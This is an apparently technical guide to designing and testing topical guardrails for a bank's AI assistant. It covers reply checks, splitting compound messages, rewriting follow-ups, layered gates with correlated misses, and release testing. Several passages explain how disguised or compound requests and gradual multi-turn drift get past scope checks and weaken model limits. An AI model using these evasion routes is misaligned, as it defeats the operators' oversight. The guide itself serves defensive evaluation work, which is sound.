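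A company that runs its own model can also turn up the weight of the system prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, compute the model's scores for each possible next word twice, once with the scope prompt ($z_{\text{scope}}$) and once with a generic one ($z_{\text{default}}$), and then exaggerate the difference:

$$z = z_{\text{scope}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{scope}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

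At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual. On a sample of OffTopicEval, raising $\alpha$ to 2 increased Llama 3.1 8B's refusal of reworded questions from 1% to 30%, but reduced its acceptance of in-scope questions from 99% to 44%. The paper describes in-scope acceptance as stable, but its table shows that it fell for all five models. The method also needs two passes through the model for every word.

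### Checking the reply

A person who disguises a request controls its wording but has much less control over the reply. If someone presents a genetics question to a bank's assistant as bank business, the message may be mostly about accounts, but a useful reply has to explain genetics. A check on the reply can therefore be simpler than a check on the message. It only has to determine whether a bank employee could properly send the reply to a customer.

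The user can also try to disguise the reply by asking for the answer in banking terms. That tends to make the answer less useful, on top of the accuracy lost by disguising the question. When Lei and colleagues reworded the exam questions for the bank helper, five models' accuracy on them fell by 12 to 14 points.

A check on the reply can use the same tools as a check on the message. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that retrieves passages from railway documents before it answers. The assistant computes the average cosine similarity between the question and those passages, and rejects the question if the average is below a threshold. It then compares the finished reply with the passages in the same way. If a bank used this check, an explanation of genetics would probably score low against the fee schedule, however the question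 was worded. A reply of "You're welcome" would probably score low too, so the bank would need to exempt short courtesies.

Very short answers are a weakness of checking only the assistant's reply. The OffTopicEval questions are multiple-choice, and the checker can't identify the subject of a one-letter reply. Giving the checker the customer's message as well helps, but it also exposes the checker to the wording that disguises the request. The bank could require the assistant to answer in full sentences that restate the question, which makes a bare letter or number less likely.

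Checking the reply also lets the bank be less strict with messages. A guard that sees only the question has to refuse anything that might lead to a bad answer. *Safe responses matter* (2026) tests a guard that also considers the reply, built for models that handle images and text. The guard kept both its misses and its refusals of safe requests below 10%, while the comparison guards refused far too much or, in one case, everything. The test was about harm, and the results were worse on unfamiliar data, but the same logic should still apply to topics. If the airport customer's message looks odd but the reply is the bank's emergency number, the bank has no reason to block either.

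A judge that works well on messages may work badly on replies. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to the input changed between 3% and 24% of harm guardrails' verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable model at checking messages and the least stable at checking replies. The bank should therefore test its judge on real replies, including off-topic ones, and set a separate threshold for replies.

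Pal and colleagues at Uber use the same model to check both messages and replies, with a separate list of what replies may contain. Their test set includes replies with poems, code and opinions, but the published results combine messages and replies, so they don't show how much checking replies adds. The checks were fast, each taking a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds on one accelerator chip, excluding network delays, because the judge writes a single word and the server can reuse most of its instructions between calls. To shorten the customer's wait further, the bank could check the reply in pieces as the model writes it.

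A reply check like Uber's inspects only the final text, so it can't undo an action the assistant has already taken, such as a transfer. If the bank's assistant can block cards or move money, the bank needs a check before each of those actions, whether or not it also checks replies.

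## Handling compound requests and follow-up messages

Most gates give each customer message one verdict. This works badly when a message contains two requests, such as "Block my card and draft my history essay," or only a fragment of a request, such as "and the second one?"

### How one score hides the off-topic part

Suppose the bank's list holds a single permitted example $p$ with the embedding (1, 0). A customer's request to block her card also has the embedding (1, 0), and her request for a history essay has (0, 1). On its own, the essay request scores 0 and the gate refuses it. If she puts both in one message, and the message's embedding is the average of its parts, then

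$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0,1) = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad \cos(m,p) = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.71$$

The more she writes about the card, the better the essay hides.

| Message | Embedding | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card request alone | (1, 0) | 1.00 | accepts |
| Essay request alone | (0, 1) | 0.00 | refuses |
| Both, in equal parts | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | accepts |
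| Three parts card, one part essay | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.95 | accepts |

To refuse the last message, the bank would need a threshold above 0.95, which would also turn away nearly everyone who describes a lost card in their own words. The bank also can't tell from a score such as 0.71 whether a message is half about an essay or is a single banking question in unusual words.

In practice, the embedding of a two-part message is only approximately the average of the embeddings of its parts. Many embedding models do take a mean, but they average the vectors for the words in the message, and each word's vector depends on the other words. *BlendX* (2024) plots messages that ask an assistant both to play music and to rate a book, and finds them in a region that captures the meaning of both requests. This is consistent with averaging but does not test it.

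### One label for two requests

NeMo Guardrails has the same weakness when a language model labels the messages. In NVIDIA's documented process, each message gets one canonical form, a short label that determines which flow runs. With the bank's flows and the catch-all refusal in place, the response to the card and essay requests depends on which label the model writes.

- With "report lost card", the customer gets the fixed text on blocking a card and no reply about the essay. That is tolerable.
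- With "ask for essay", no specific flow matches, so the catch-all refuses the whole message and the card stays active.
- A combined label such as "report lost card and ask for essay" doesn't match the lost card flow either, so the customer gets the same refusal.

If she had asked about card fees in the same message, the model might have written the essay too, because the card-fee flow has no fixed reply.

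Rebedea and colleagues' 2023 banking test could hardly have exposed this. *NLU++* (Casanueva, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) compares datasets and shows that the standard collection of banking questions, which has 77 intents, gives every message exactly one label.

### How often customers combine requests

There seem to be few good figures on how often people combine requests in one message. The standard test sets for compound requests don't show this, because their builders chose the proportions. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes one called MixATIS, which joins separate requests with "and" so that about 30% of messages have one intent, 50% have two and 20% have three. For *MIntRec2.0* (2024), a benchmark of conversations, six annotators looked for up to three likely intents in each of 3,230 utterances. They found a second one in only 136, or 4.2%, though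 a bank's customers may behave differently.

The 2,071 banking messages in NLU++ have an average of 2.25 labels each, but a message with several labels may contain only one request. Casanueva and colleagues break each request into reusable pieces, so "I need to increase my overdraft" gets three labels (change, overdraft and higher). A bank that wants to know how common compound requests are should count them in a few hundred of its own logged messages.

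Messages that mix a permitted request with an off-topic one seem to have received much less attention. Research on detecting out-of-scope messages often excludes them by definition. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), for example, assumes that every utterance has one intent, either in scope or out of scope. The corpus it uses allowed several intents per utterance, so the researchers adapted the labels to give each utterance only one.

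### Splitting the message

The usual remedy is to split the message before it reaches the gate. A small language model, or a set of rules based on connecting words, divides the message into separate requests, and the gate scores each one. The app passes the accepted requests to the general model and adds a fixed sentence that declines the rest. For the compound message, the customer would learn how to block her card and then read that the assistant can't help with the rest.

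The app has to withhold the refused part of a compound request from the general model. If it forwards the original message with a note that part of it is off-topic, staying on permitted topics again depends on the model following an instruction.

*Known Intents, New Combinations* (Nandy, 2026) compared splitting a message into separate requests with reading it whole. The test used ten everyday requests, such as checking the weather or cancelling a meeting, combined in pairs and triples. The whole-message systems trained on single requests and 27 of the 45 possible pairs. The splitting system trained only on single requests and found the boundaries between them using a short hand-written list of connecting phrases. The table gives the percentage of messages for which each system found exactly the right set of requests, averaged over three training runs.

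| Test messages | Whole message, simple classifier | Whole message, tiny BERT | Split into clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| New pairs | 81.4 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| New pairs, new connecting phrases | 55.7 | 77.6 | 93.9 |
| New pairs in longer, noisier messages | 18.8 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| New pairs, new wording of each request | 15.5 | 11.0 | 49.8 |
| Three requests, new connecting phrases | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 |

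Splitting scored about five points lower on familiar pairs and higher everywhere else. The zeros in the last row are less surprising than they look, because the whole-message systems had never trained on a message with three requests. *SPM* (2023), an earlier paper on splitting, also notes that whole-message systems can't generalize to messages with more requests than those in their training data.

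For a bank, the result on longer, noisier messages matters most, because worried customers write that way. When Nandy gave the splitting system the correct boundaries, its score on these messages rose from 62.5% to 100%, so the splitter had caused every error. If a gate's splitter misses a boundary, the essay stays attached to the card request and the averaging problem returns. A language model would probably find boundaries better than a fixed list of phrases, though Nandy didn't test one.

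The main test is synthetic. Results were similar on a smaller set of 240 hand-written messages, where splitting scored 97.5% on new pairs, against 41.3% and 16.7% for the whole-message systems. But both sets contained only requests that the assistant supported. The study shows that splitting helps software recognize what a customer wants, and a bank would still have to measure how well it separates permitted requests from off-topic ones.

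### Asking about the whole message instead

A language-model judge can sometimes handle a compound message without splitting it if it is instructed to check whether any part of the message requests something outside the scope statement. If it is asked only whether the message is on-topic, it may well classify the message about the card and the essay as on-topic, because half of it is.

Casanueva and colleagues offer some indirect support. They compared classifiers that work from one fixed embedding of the message with a model that answers a separate yes-or-no question for each possible label. With about 100 training messages, the best embedding classifier reached an F1 of 59.1 on the banking data, and the question-answering model reached 80.3. With most of the dataset used for training, the gap narrowed, and the scores were 90.3 and 93.1. The question-answering model takes a lot of computation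 because it must answer 48 questions for each banking message, but a topical gate might need only two or three.

However, a yes-or-no verdict on the whole message doesn't identify which part to answer. The bank could use the verdict to decide which messages to split, and skip splitting for the rest.

### What splitting costs

Every extra part gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. If the gate wrongly refuses a share $r$ of legitimate parts, and its errors are independent, a legitimate message with $n$ parts loses at least one of them with probability

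$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

At a false-refusal rate of 5%, a message with four legitimate parts has an 18.5% chance of having at least one wrongly refused, assuming errors are independent. To bring that chance down to 5%, the bank would have to cut the rate per part to about 1.3%. In practice, errors are probably not independent. If a customer writes in dialect, the gate may wrongly refuse all four parts or none. Fewer messages would then be affected, but each would have more parts refused.

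The effect on total traffic depends on how many messages are compound. If 4.2% of legitimate messages have two parts and the rest have one, the share that loses at least one part rises only from 5% to 5.2%. If half have two parts, it rises to 7.4%. Losing one part is usually less serious than having the whole message refused, if the assistant says what it left out.

Splitting also produces fragments that aren't requests, such as the first sentence of this customer's message: "Hi, someone stole my bag on the train this morning. Can you block my card and write a complaint to the train company?"

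| Part | If the gate scores it alone | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | Resembles no banking example, so the gate may refuse it | Let it through |
| "Someone stole my bag on the train this morning" | Looks off-topic | Keep it as background to the card request |
| "Block my card" | Accepts | Answer |
| "Write a complaint to the train company" | Refuses | Decline |

The splitter therefore has to label each part as a request, a courtesy or background, and the gate should score only the requests. This creates a small loophole, because the gate won't score an off-topic request that the splitter mistakes for background. A check on the reply can catch some of these requests.

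Distressed customers may devote much of a message to explaining their circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Multi-intent distressed call* demonstrates a council phone line with a fictional caller who reports missed bin collections, damp, a shouting neighbour, a threatening council tax letter and a car blocking the driveway. The caller also says that "the kids are scared" and "I'm at the end of my tether". A gate that scored those two remarks separately would probably classify them as off-topic, although they are the best evidence that the caller needs a person.

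The demonstration uses a language model to extract the five issues, acknowledges the four extracted with the most confidence, and holds the fifth for a later turn. A bank that copies the four-issue limit should rank requests by urgency instead, since a vaguely worded report of a stolen card might rank fifth in confidence and be held.

Some parts of a compound request also depend on each other. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) gives the example of a patient who says good morning, cancels a medical appointment and asks for "a new one". On its own, "a new one" is ambiguous, so the splitter has to rewrite it as a request for a new appointment. If the assistant carried out the cancellation and a gate wrongly refused the rebooking, the patient would have no appointment. Similarly, a bank customer who writes "cancel my card and send me another" could be left without a card.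 When a gate refuses one of two linked actions, the assistant should ask the user before it carries out the other.

### Follow-ups that resemble no example

Suppose the assistant has described two savings accounts and the customer types "and the second one?" The message is in scope, but it contains no banking word and resembles nothing on the bank's list. An allowlist gate that checks only this message will probably block it.

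A follow-up message may be an answer to the assistant's own question. Casanueva and colleagues include "The savings one" among their banking messages, which a customer might say when asked which account to close. They acknowledge that some messages make sense only after the assistant's previous turn, and they leave a later component to work out the context.

Off-topic requests can be just as short. If the assistant has declined to write an essay and the customer replies, "Go on, just a short one," a blocklist gate will pass the reply because nothing in its wording is forbidden.

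NeMo Guardrails handles follow-up messages better when the model writes the labels than in embeddings-only mode. The labeling prompt includes the earlier turns, so the model can work out what "the second one" refers to.

### The last message or a window of turns

*Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much conversation history helps. Detectors were trained on task-oriented dialogues covering 150 intents, with about six earlier turns per message, and six of the detectors were run both with the history and with the last message alone. On the full dataset, history raised the F1 for recognizing permitted intents by 15 to 24 points, from 23.3 to 44.8 for one typical detector. The F1 for spotting out-of-domain messages rose by only 3 to 8 points and stayed at or below 23.

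In this test, the earlier turns mostly helped the detectors recognize legitimate messages, which a bank needs for follow-ups. The detectors build on BERT, a language model from 2018, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. Lang and colleagues also removed greetings and similar remarks from the data, so the results don't show how the detectors would treat "ok, thanks".

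More history isn't always better. With half the training messages, a basic form of the paper's detector spotted out-of-domain messages slightly better using three earlier turns (F1 of 40.7) than using the full history (37.1). The full history gave better results (46.8 against 43.3) only after the detector was trained to discard irrelevant information. Training on unlabelled messages made a far bigger difference, raising the out-of-domain F1 on the full dataset from 21.5 to 54.8. These messages were a mixture of permitted and out-of-domain ones, which a bank can collect by keeping its logs.

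A similarity gate that checks a window of recent turns shouldn't join them into one text. Three banking questions followed by a request for an essay would form the same three-to-one mixture that scored 0.95 above. The longer a customer has talked about her account, the easier it becomes to get an off-topic request past the gate.

A language model can also judge only the last message and treat the earlier ones in the window as context. The out-of-scope study on multi-party conversations prompts its models this way. When Sreedhar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo classify the last turn step by step with the conversation as context, it caught 57.6% of the human-written banking distractors. When it acted as the assistant in the same conversations, it declined 52.5% of them. With only about 100 distractors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

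### Drift across turns

A conversation can also leave the permitted topics gradually. In one of the dialogues that Sreedhar and colleagues used, a customer asks a bank about foreign exchange transactions. In a human-written distractor, the customer mentions a trip to Japan and asks whether the visa application needs to show where the money comes from. The next question could be about the visa itself, and the one after that about hotels in Tokyo. Each message is close in topic to the one before it, so a gate that compares neighbouring turns would not flag any of them.

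Long conversations also seem to weaken the general model's own limits. Sreedhar and colleagues inserted distractors at different points in 20 banking conversations and measured how often each model engaged with them.

| Model | First turn | Fifth turn | Ninth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 26% | 43% | 52% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before training | 22% | 71% | 86% |
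| NVIDIA 43B, trained to stay on topic | 0% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-4-Turbo's rise is too small to mean much with so few conversations, but the untrained NVIDIA model went from resisting most distractors to engaging with nearly all of them. Similarly, OffTopicEval found that models refused less after answering one disguised request.

A gate that scores only the last message against a fixed list avoids this problem. That is the strongest argument for leaving earlier turns out of the score, even though follow-up messages need them.

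A flat refusal can seem abrupt to a customer who has drifted off topic unintentionally. Sreedhar and colleagues also generated replies that steer the customer back. In one example, a customer arranging an international transfer asks how banks choose their security questions. The assistant briefly acknowledges the question, then returns to the password reset that the transfer requires.

### Rewriting the follow-up as a full question

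In a third approach, a language model rewrites the latest message so that it makes sense by itself, and the gate scores the rewritten message. "And the second one?" becomes "What interest does the second savings account pay?" "Go on, just a short one" becomes a request for a short history essay, which the gate can block.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a public assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a research archive. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each follow-up as a standalone question, using up to three earlier turns, and the assistant searches its documents with the result. The same model also acts as the topical gate. It explicitly permits greetings, as well as questions about submissions and structural biology, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. The rewriting was meant to improve the document search, so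 a builder who copies the design should make sure that the gate also receives the rewritten question.

The help desk keeps at most 500 conversation histories in memory and drops the one that has been idle longest when it needs room. A bank with a similar limit could lose the history of a customer who puts her phone down for an hour. When she returns and types "and the second one?", the rewriter would no longer have the earlier messages it needs to rewrite her question.

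Rewriting can also introduce errors. After a long exchange about savings, a model might turn "Where should I go in August?" into "Where should I go in August with my savings?", which makes a travel question more similar to the permitted examples. The rewriting instruction should therefore tell the model to replace words such as "it" or "the second one" with what they refer to, and to add nothing else.

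| What the gate scores | "And the second one?" | Drift toward hotels in Tokyo | Extra work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last message | Probably refuses it | Judges each message afresh | None | Refusing legitimate follow-ups |
| Several turns joined into one text | May accept it | Earlier banking turns hide it | Little | Averaging |
| The last message, judged by a model that sees earlier turns | Can interpret it | Can catch it, but earlier turns may sway the model | A model call | Long or misleading history |
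| A rewritten standalone question | Can interpret it | Judges the new question afresh | A model call, then the gate | A bad rewrite |

For the bank, the rewritten question is probably the best of these options. One model call could fill in the missing references and then split the message into separate requests. There seem to be no published measurements of that combination in a topical gate, so the bank would have to test it on its own conversations.

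The bank can reduce the added computation by skipping the rewrite on the first message of a conversation, which has nothing to refer back to. When the model can't resolve what a follow-up refers to, the assistant should ask "Which account do you mean?" because a refusal would make the customer think the bank won't discuss her savings.

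## Combining the layers and testing the whole before release

The usual argument for combining layers is that one will catch what another misses, but any layer that can refuse an off-topic message can also refuse a legitimate one.

### An order of checks for the bank

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first. For the bank, the order could be:

1. The similarity gate scores the message using two thresholds. It accepts messages above the upper one, refuses those below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided. This is fast, and the same message always gets the same verdict.
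2. The topic judge rules on the undecided messages, with the scope statement in its prompt. It can separate a question about a mortgage payment from a request for mortgage advice.
3. The general model answers, with the scope in its system prompt. It has the whole conversation, so it can steer back a customer who has drifted off topic.
4. The reply check inspects the draft answer, where a disguised task is easier to spot.

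The app rewrites follow-ups and splits compound messages before step 1.

None of these layers should determine whether a customer may move money. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software-security nonprofit, recommends running deterministic, auditable authorization checks outside the language model.

The upper threshold is the weak point of this order. A disguised request full of banking words scores high and skips the judge, so only steps 3 and 4 can catch it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar weakness in automated grading, where a cheap judge decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a fallback judge. The combination can beat the fallback alone only on cases that the cheap judge gets right and the fallback gets wrong, and the best setups had at most 14 of those per graded test set. The main reason to put a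 similarity gate first is therefore to reduce cost.

Pal and colleagues considered the same two-stage design at Uber and chose a language-model judge alone. They rated the two designs equally accurate, though they published only ratings for this comparison. They found the combination harder to run because every assistant needs its own store of examples. A bank with one assistant has less to maintain, but if it can host a judge that answers in a tenth of a second, it could drop step 1 and probably lose little. It shouldn't pick a very small judge to save time, however, because the smallest model in Uber's comparison approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests and took 81 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the chosen model.

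### How errors combine

Suppose two layers check every message and either can refuse it. A legitimate message has to pass both. If the layers wrongly refuse shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of legitimate messages, and their errors are independent, the pair refuses

$$1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)$$

With 3% each, that is 5.9%.

An off-topic message gets through only if both layers miss it. If the layers have miss rates of 10% and 20% and their errors are independent, together they miss 2% of off-topic messages. If the second layer misses every message the first does, together they still miss 10%, and the second layer only adds false refusals.

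The table applies these rates to 10,000 messages, of which 200 are off-topic. The similarity gate misses 20% and the judge misses 10%. All the rates are invented.

| Design | Legitimate messages refused | Off-topic messages let through | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity gate alone | 294 | 40 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 294 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Both must accept, independent misses | 579 | 4 | 9,546 |
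| Both must accept, fully shared misses | 579 | 20 | 9,546 |
| Judge rules only on uncertain scores | 196 | 32 | 1,534 |

In the last row, the gate refuses 0.5% of legitimate messages outright and sends 15% to the judge, which refuses a tenth of those. It accepts 8% of off-topic messages outright and sends 32% to the judge, which accepts a quarter of those. The judge's error rates are higher here because it gets only the hard cases.

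Compared with the judge alone, requiring both layers to accept stops at most 16 more off-topic messages and turns away 285 more customers. That is worthwhile only if missing an off-topic message does at least about 18 times as much harm as turning away a customer. Using the judge only for uncertain scores turns away the fewest customers, which probably matters more to a bank than blocking a few more requests for poems.

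Uber's tests show this trade-off. When Pal and colleagues gave their judge a list of forbidden intents as well as the permitted ones, it blocked 96.8% of off-topic messages, up from 93.5%, but its false refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. On the bank's 10,000 messages, the same changes would block about 7 more off-topic messages and wrongly refuse about 450 more permitted ones.

The combined rate can also be worse than the separate rates imply. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined seven defences against attempts to extract harmful answers. The strictest one refused 39% of harmless prompts by itself. In separate tests, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one defence, but the assembled stack refused 83%, which the paper attributes to interactions between the defences. The bank's layers can interact too, because rewriting a follow-up changes the text the gate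 scores, so the bank has to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

### Why layers miss the same messages

Two similarity gates with different embedding models would probably both accept a disguised request, because both models' embeddings reflect its vocabulary. Two language-model judges were probably trained on much of the same text and may misinterpret the same ambiguous sentence. Some messages are hard to classify from their wording.

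Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents' proposed actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same cases. Two language-model judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, the second judge would have caught about 53 of the first one's misses, but it caught 30. A layer of hand-written text patterns, which missed 75 actions by itself, caught 52 of the 59 that one of the judges missed.

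A judge from a different vendor didn't help much, because its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as theirs did with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Adding a second, more accurate judge is therefore a poor way to get an independent check.

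Yang's correlations give a rough estimate for the bank. If $\varphi$ is the correlation between two layers' misses, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their miss rates, the pair misses

$$u_1 u_2 + \varphi\sqrt{u_1(1-u_1)\,u_2(1-u_2)}$$

The median $\varphi$ for pairs of judges was 0.34, counting any referral to a human as a catch. At that $\varphi$, two checks with miss rates of 10% and 20% would both miss about 6% of cases, roughly midway between the 2% and 10% above. This estimate is only a guide, since Yang's cases were actions and nobody was adapting their wording to get past the checks.

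A layer that uses different evidence is more likely to catch what the others miss. The reply check is one example, because it uses the answer as well as the question. A rule that blocks any reply containing program code might be another, since an account assistant has no reason to write code. That rule would have stopped Chris White's Python script. But different evidence isn't enough to make a layer reliable. Yang's pattern layer missed 53% of the actions in a set its rules weren't written for.

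Improving one layer may not improve the whole stack. Yang added rules that cut the pattern layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

A new layer should be judged on the messages that earlier layers accepted. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking models' answers, shows that adding a check raises the share of correct answers among those that passed earlier checks only if it accepts the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. The bank can make the same comparison between permitted and off-topic messages by running every layer on every test message, even after one layer has refused it. Live logs may lack these results because some gateways, such as API7's, stop at the first check that blocks a request.

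### Whether a capable model still needs an outside gate

The best models that Lei and colleagues tested in 2025 refused at least 95% of disguised questions when told their scope, but the researchers still considered even the strongest unreliable. Suppose the bank's model lets through 5% of off-topic requests. If 200 of 10,000 messages are off-topic, 10 will get past the model. Adding a gate with a 3% false refusal rate would stop at most those 10 and wrongly refuse about 294 on-topic messages.

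The savings on model calls are also small. If 2% of messages are off-topic and the gate stops 90% of them, it avoids at most 1.8% of the general model's calls, so it saves money only if a check costs less than 1.8% of an answer. An embedding probably meets that limit, but a judge with a long scope statement may not. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes guards that write out their reasoning as hard to use in high-traffic, real-time products. The bank would also have to keep two descriptions of its scope consistent. If it adds savings accounts to the system prompt but not to the gate, the gate will refuse questions about them.

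The better arguments for a gate are control and auditability. OWASP advises against using a system prompt for strict control, and prefers an independent system that inspects the output. Its concern is security, and a stray poem is hardly a breach. Still, a similarity gate leaves a record that an auditor can check, with a score, a threshold and the closest example. A system prompt leaves only the reply. (A language-model judge is somewhere in between, because it has some of the same weaknesses as the model it checks.)

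The gate also matters more when off-topic traffic surges. If screenshots of the assistant spread and half of all messages become off-topic, a gate that stops 90% of the off-topic messages avoids 45% of calls to the model.

A strong model is therefore a reason to loosen the gate so that it refuses only messages far from anything the bank does. The scope instructions can handle near-scope messages. At a false refusal rate of 0.2%, the gate would wrongly refuse about 20 in every 10,000 legitimate messages, and it would still stop most requests for poems and essays if the examples are good.

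### The test set

The bank needs separate test groups, because a good average can hide a bad result in one of them.

- In-scope messages from real logs, with urgent ones such as stolen cards in a group of their own.
- Near-scope messages on both sides of the line, half of which the assistant should answer.
- Off-topic messages at several distances from banking.
- Compound messages, with a separate result for each half.
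- Disguised requests from people who may try again after a refusal.
- Messages in every language the bank serves, including permitted ones.
- Follow-ups, which testers send as part of a whole conversation.

*Know Thy Enemy* (2026), a paper on training models to resist manipulation, sorts requests outside a system prompt's scope into four levels, which can serve as a checklist for writing tests. The examples here come from the bank.

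| Level | Example for the bank |
|---|---|
| Same domain, related topic | "Which mortgage should I take?" |
| Same domain, unrelated topic | "How do central banks set interest rates?" |
| Different domain, loosely related topic | "How much should I tip in Tokyo?" |
| Different domain, unrelated topic | "Write me a poem about autumn." |

Compound messages need a scoring rule before the test starts. Uber's gate blocked 92.2% of messages that added an off-topic or hostile request to a legitimate one. Pal and colleagues report that the gate's false refusal rate is 3.6% if blocking those messages counts as correct and 17.1% if it counts as an error. Both figures would mislead a bank that wants only the legitimate part of such a message answered. Replies that refer the customer to a person also need a scoring rule. In Yang's study, changing whether these referrals counted as catches reversed five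 conclusions.

Averages across topics can mislead as well. With the same judge, Pal and colleagues found that the banking assistant wrongly blocked 6.4% of legitimate messages and the travel assistant 0.8%. (Uber reports a rate below 1% in production, on its own traffic.)

NeMo Guardrails includes a tool for part of this testing. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_topical*, the tool holds back 30% of the example messages in a configuration by default, tests at most three per intent, and counts wrong labels, next steps and replies. Those examples all belong to flows the builder wrote, so if an assistant has only permitted flows, the tool doesn't test whether it refuses off-topic requests, such as one for a poem.

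### How many messages are enough

If the assistant makes no errors on $n$ independent test messages, its true error rate may still be above zero. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives a limit by finding the largest error rate $p$ that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

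With 300 messages and no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound applies only to requests like those tested. A clean result on 300 requests for poems and recipes gives no evidence about disguised ones. The messages also have to be independent. If a language model writes 30 versions of each of 10 requests, the bank is closer to 10 tests than 300. Pal and colleagues split their messages into one set for improving the gate and another for testing it, and they keep near-duplicates and messages from the same conversation in the same set.

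An assistant that wrongly refuses one message in 200 would pass a 300-message test that allows no failures only 22% of the time. That standard may be right for messages about stolen cards, but elsewhere the bank should tolerate some failures and calculate the bound on the failure rate from the number it finds.

### When a check fails or times out

If the judge doesn't answer in time, the app can fail open, letting the message through, or fail closed, refusing it. API7's gateway fails closed by default and has separate settings for requests and replies. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of 2024 the Azure OpenAI harm filter fails open when it is down or late, and the only sign that a request went unfiltered is an error message in the result.

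For a topical gate, failing open is usually better. Suppose the judge times out on 1% of the 10,000 messages. Failing closed would block 98 legitimate requests in order to stop two off-topic ones. If the gate failed open, the general model's scope instructions would still apply to those two. A harm filter, or a check before an action such as a transfer, should fail closed.

Very long messages need a different rule, because otherwise anyone could skip the gate by adding padding. Uber's gate rejects prompts above a fixed length, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. The bank could ask the customer to shorten the message.

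### Wording refusals and keeping logs

The bank's fixed refusal shouldn't accuse the customer of misuse. It could read: "I can help with accounts, cards, payments and fees. If that's what you need, please try asking another way, or choose 'Talk to a person'. If your card is lost or stolen, open Cards and choose Block card." An outage needs its own text, such as "I can't check your question right now," because a customer who reads "I can't help with that" may conclude that the bank doesn't handle the subject.

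For each message, the log should record every layer's verdict, score, threshold and delay, the version of the scope statement, and the model that answered. It should also record timeouts and whether the customer rephrased or asked for a person. Uber keeps message text out of its routine records. It samples and redacts the text it needs for improvements, restricts access to it and deletes it after a set period. A bank should do at least as much, because its customers' messages contain account details.

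The refusal rate in those logs isn't an error rate. To estimate errors, Pal and colleagues have a stronger model label live messages without seeing the gate's verdict. People then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since the gate and the stronger model may make the same mistake. Shaheen and Mendelson warn that a gate may refuse some groups of users more than others, so the bank should break down its results by language and topic.

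### When to test again

A change to the embedding model, scope statement, examples, any judge's prompt or the general model requires a full retest, because each can affect what the customer receives.

Some changes happen without the bank's knowledge. One of Yang's judges was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the version name attached to each response. Results can also vary within a single version. A model recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet raised 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in another, where the prompts and their delivery differed.

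Software upgrades can have similar effects. API7 found that some semantic policies with an empty value in their settings had never screened any traffic, though the dashboard showed them as active. Its upgrade to version 1.0.0 repaired some of them, so they could suddenly start refusing requests. A bank can catch both problems by sending a few known messages every day, including a request for a poem and a report of a lost card.

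Uber first runs each new version of a policy on live traffic without letting it block anything, then enforces it on a limited basis, and keeps the old version ready to restore. The bank could do the same. Improving one thing often makes another worse. In one of Uber's tests, a second revision of the permitted list cut misses from 5.1% to 2.7% but raised false refusals from 2.7% to 3.9%, though the two versions were tested on different messages.

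### Acceptance table

The bank should set its limits before it runs the test. In the table below, a row passes only if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit. With 1,000 messages and a limit of 2%, for example, the assistant may fail at most 12 times, even though 20 failures would be exactly 2%. The test uses 2,900 messages, which one person could label in about three working days at half a minute each.

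Three rows fail, so this version isn't ready. The bank could clarify the line about loans in its scope statement, repair the splitter and add Polish examples, then retest with new messages. It could also launch without Polish and send customers who write in Polish to a person.

*Illustrative only: every limit and count is invented.*

| Test group | Messages | What counts as a failure | Failures | 95% upper bound | Limit | Result |
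|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope, ordinary | 1,000 | Refused | 12 | 1.9% | 2% | Pass |
| In scope, urgent | 300 | Refused | 0 | 0.99% | 1% | Pass |
| Near-scope, permitted | 200 | Refused | 9 | 7.7% | 8% | Pass |
| Near-scope, not permitted | 200 | Answered | 17 | 12.5% | 10% | Fail |
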